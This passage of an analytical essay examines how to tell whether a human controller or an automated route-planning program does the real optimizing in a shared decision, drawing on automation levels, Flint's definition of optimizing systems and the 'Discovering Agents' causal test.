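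When the AI cut six actions to two, it did much of the selecting, yet people apparently felt about as responsible as if they had chosen from all six. Their choices added little, since decisions were more accurate when the AI left only one action. People could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which keep people feeling responsible without giving them a meaningful decision.

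Observers have biases too. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held a human more causally responsible than an AI when both intended a harmful outcome, even if the human was further from that outcome in the chain of events.

### Approvals, vetoes, filters and criteria

A controller who approves every route could be checking each one carefully and finding nothing wrong, or pressing the button without looking. Both cases are at level 5, leave the same record, and have a share of zero on Douer and Meyer's measure. The difference shows only when the program makes a mistake. An airline could test for it in a simulator by adding bad routes to the program's proposals and counting how many she rejects.

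A controller who has stopped using her veto may still influence which routes a program chooses. Suppose the program is at level 6 and has learned from her past vetoes that she rejects any route within 30 miles of the storm, so it no longer proposes such routes. She may then veto nothing for months, and her record will look like that of someone who has stopped paying attention, even though her preferences rule out hundreds of routes every evening.

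Filtering can settle a decision before the decision stage. If the program discards 990 of the 1,000 routes because of its wind readings, the controller can pick freely among the remaining ten, and the profile shows a low level of automation for the decision. But if the wind readings were wrong and the program discarded the best 200 routes, she can't do better than the 201st, which amounts to 2.3 bits of optimization.

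Sometimes neither the controller nor the program sets the criterion. An airline's engineers might have told the program to minimise delay, with no weight on turbulence. The program then finds the fastest route, the controller approves it, and the passengers sit through half an hour of turbulence. A route that ranks first for delay scores 9.97 bits by that criterion, but if it ranks 300th for comfort, it scores only 1.7 bits for comfort. The ten levels and the four stages both leave out the engineers who chose the criterion.

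The engineers did only part of the optimizing. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, while the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Likewise, the airline's engineers chose the program's goal, perhaps years ago, and the program searches for routes every evening. A map would need to show both the engineers' choice and the program's search, and when each takes place.

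The analyst also has to choose the criterion before looking at the result. *Defining optimization* points out that one could claim any outcome was exactly what the system was optimizing for. For example, a program that sends a flight through the worst of the hail would score very well if the aim were to hit as much hail as possible.

### Optimization without a separate optimizer

The question of which party optimizes may be badly posed. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, even when disturbed on the way. This definition applies to the whole system and doesn't require dividing it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

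One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it still arrives at the right answer. Another is a tree, which keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch. It makes no sense to look for the part of the tree that does the optimizing. Flint compares this with asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

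To apply this to the controller and the program, one would introduce a disturbance and see whether flights still get past the storm with little delay. The storm could change direction, a pilot could refuse a clearance, or a new controller could come on shift. If flights keep arriving nearly on time, the controller, program, pilots and aircraft together form an optimizing system. This differs from counting bits, because a controller who picks the best of 1,000 routes by luck scores 9.97 bits but will probably do badly when the storm moves.

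Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties, and all of them are useful here:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. The pair might cope with a moving storm but not with a faulty wind sensor.
- Duality is how clearly the system divides into something that optimizes and something that it optimizes. The aircraft's path is clearly the thing being improved, but there may be no clean division between the controller and the program that improve it.
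- Retargetability is whether a tiny change can point the system at a different target. Changing one number in the program's scoring, from delay to fuel, might redirect every flight.

Testing for retargetability is a practical way to locate the criterion. If changing that number redirects the flights, the program's scoring largely sets the target. If the controller keeps sending the fastest routes anyway, the target depends more on her. One could also give her new instructions and see whether the flights change.

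The comparison with orbits is too strong for this pair, because the controller still finds the 50th-best route without the program, whereas there is no orbit without the star. Each party can do part of the job alone, so we can partly say who contributes what, though the answer depends on the baseline. The definition is also hard to apply to a program that calculates the best route in a single step, because there is no intermediate guess to disturb.

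### Changing what each party's choices do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test meant to identify which parties are agents. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops the water very well, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

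A thermostat is a less obvious case. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI programs the same way, because a program doesn't adapt once its training has finished, but the training process would have produced a different program if the program's actions had different effects.

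Suppose a neighbouring control centre starts holding every flight from the north for ten minutes. The controller hears about it and stops sending flights that way. The program keeps recommending northern routes because its estimates of delay come from old data. She passes the test for this decision and the program fails it, though the program and its engineers may pass together if the engineers would retrain it. The program responds to new wind readings every minute, but that isn't enough to pass, because its rule for turning readings into routes stays the same.

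This test distinguishes between the two controllers who approve everything. The one who checks each route would start rejecting northern ones, while the one who never looks would keep approving them. The test can also detect the effect of an unused veto. In one of their examples, a human can override a machine's decisions, and the machine's best policy generally depends on how that override works. If the program's engineers learned that the controller would now accept routes within 15 miles of the storm, and the program proposed routes closer to the storm after retraining, then her veto had been affecting the routes even though she never used it.

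Another of their examples is a common machine learning design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions by following the scores that another, the critic, gives to each option. Both count as agents in their analysis, but the critic adapts when actions start to have different results in the world, while the actor adapts only when the scores change. A controller who trusts her program completely and always sends the top-scoring route is in the actor's position. She responds only to the scores, so any response to the storm has to come from the program or the people who maintain it.

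Kenton and colleagues add that an analyst can treat actor and critic as one agent by using a coarser description. What counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes. If she leaves out the controller's choice but keeps the clearance that follows from it, their method labels the clearance as the decision. The test's result therefore depends partly on the description, but the analyst must state which description she is using.

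The method has particular trouble with cooperation, because it assigns all decisions to a single agent when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct in later work, though Flint would presumably mind it less. The method therefore separates the controller from the program most easily when their goals differ, which is also when Douer and Meyer's measure assigns more influence to a much weaker human.

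The causal test is better at prediction than the allocation schemes because it involves changing something and seeing who adapts. It can identify the goal and the party that pursues it, but not where the options came from. Kenton and colleagues provide proofs and worked examples, but no experiments on people and machines at work. Their proofs assume that every agent responds optimally to each change, so a tired controller who takes a week to get used to the new holding rule might appear to have no goal.

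### Authority and information flow

The allocation schemes were not designed to show who does the optimizing. Parasuraman and colleagues offered theirs as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A level of automation mainly describes authority and the flow of information: who may send a clearance, who can stop it, and who hears about it and when.

These facts are useful in themselves. A controller at level 6 must know that the program will act unless she objects. Investigators of a bad reroute need to know whether she could have stopped it, whoever found the route. A designer can also read these facts from a specification before anybody builds the system, whereas counting bits requires a ranked set of options and the causal test requires something to experiment on. The stages also help to measure influence, since Douer and Meyer took the structure of their model from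 them.

Problems start when people assume that someone with authority over a decision also influences it. Douer and Meyer criticise demands to keep a human in the loop because such demands can leave a person answerable for results she hardly affected. A company could satisfy such a demand by adding an approval button that the controller always presses. The system would go from level 7 to level 5, but every flight would take the same route as before.

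Listing a few facts beside the level would make it easier to see who does the optimizing. An entry for a routing program might read: "Level 3. The airline sets the weights for delay and fuel. The program discards 997 of about 1,000 routes before the controller sees any. In simulator trials, replacing the controller with a novice added two minutes to the average delay."
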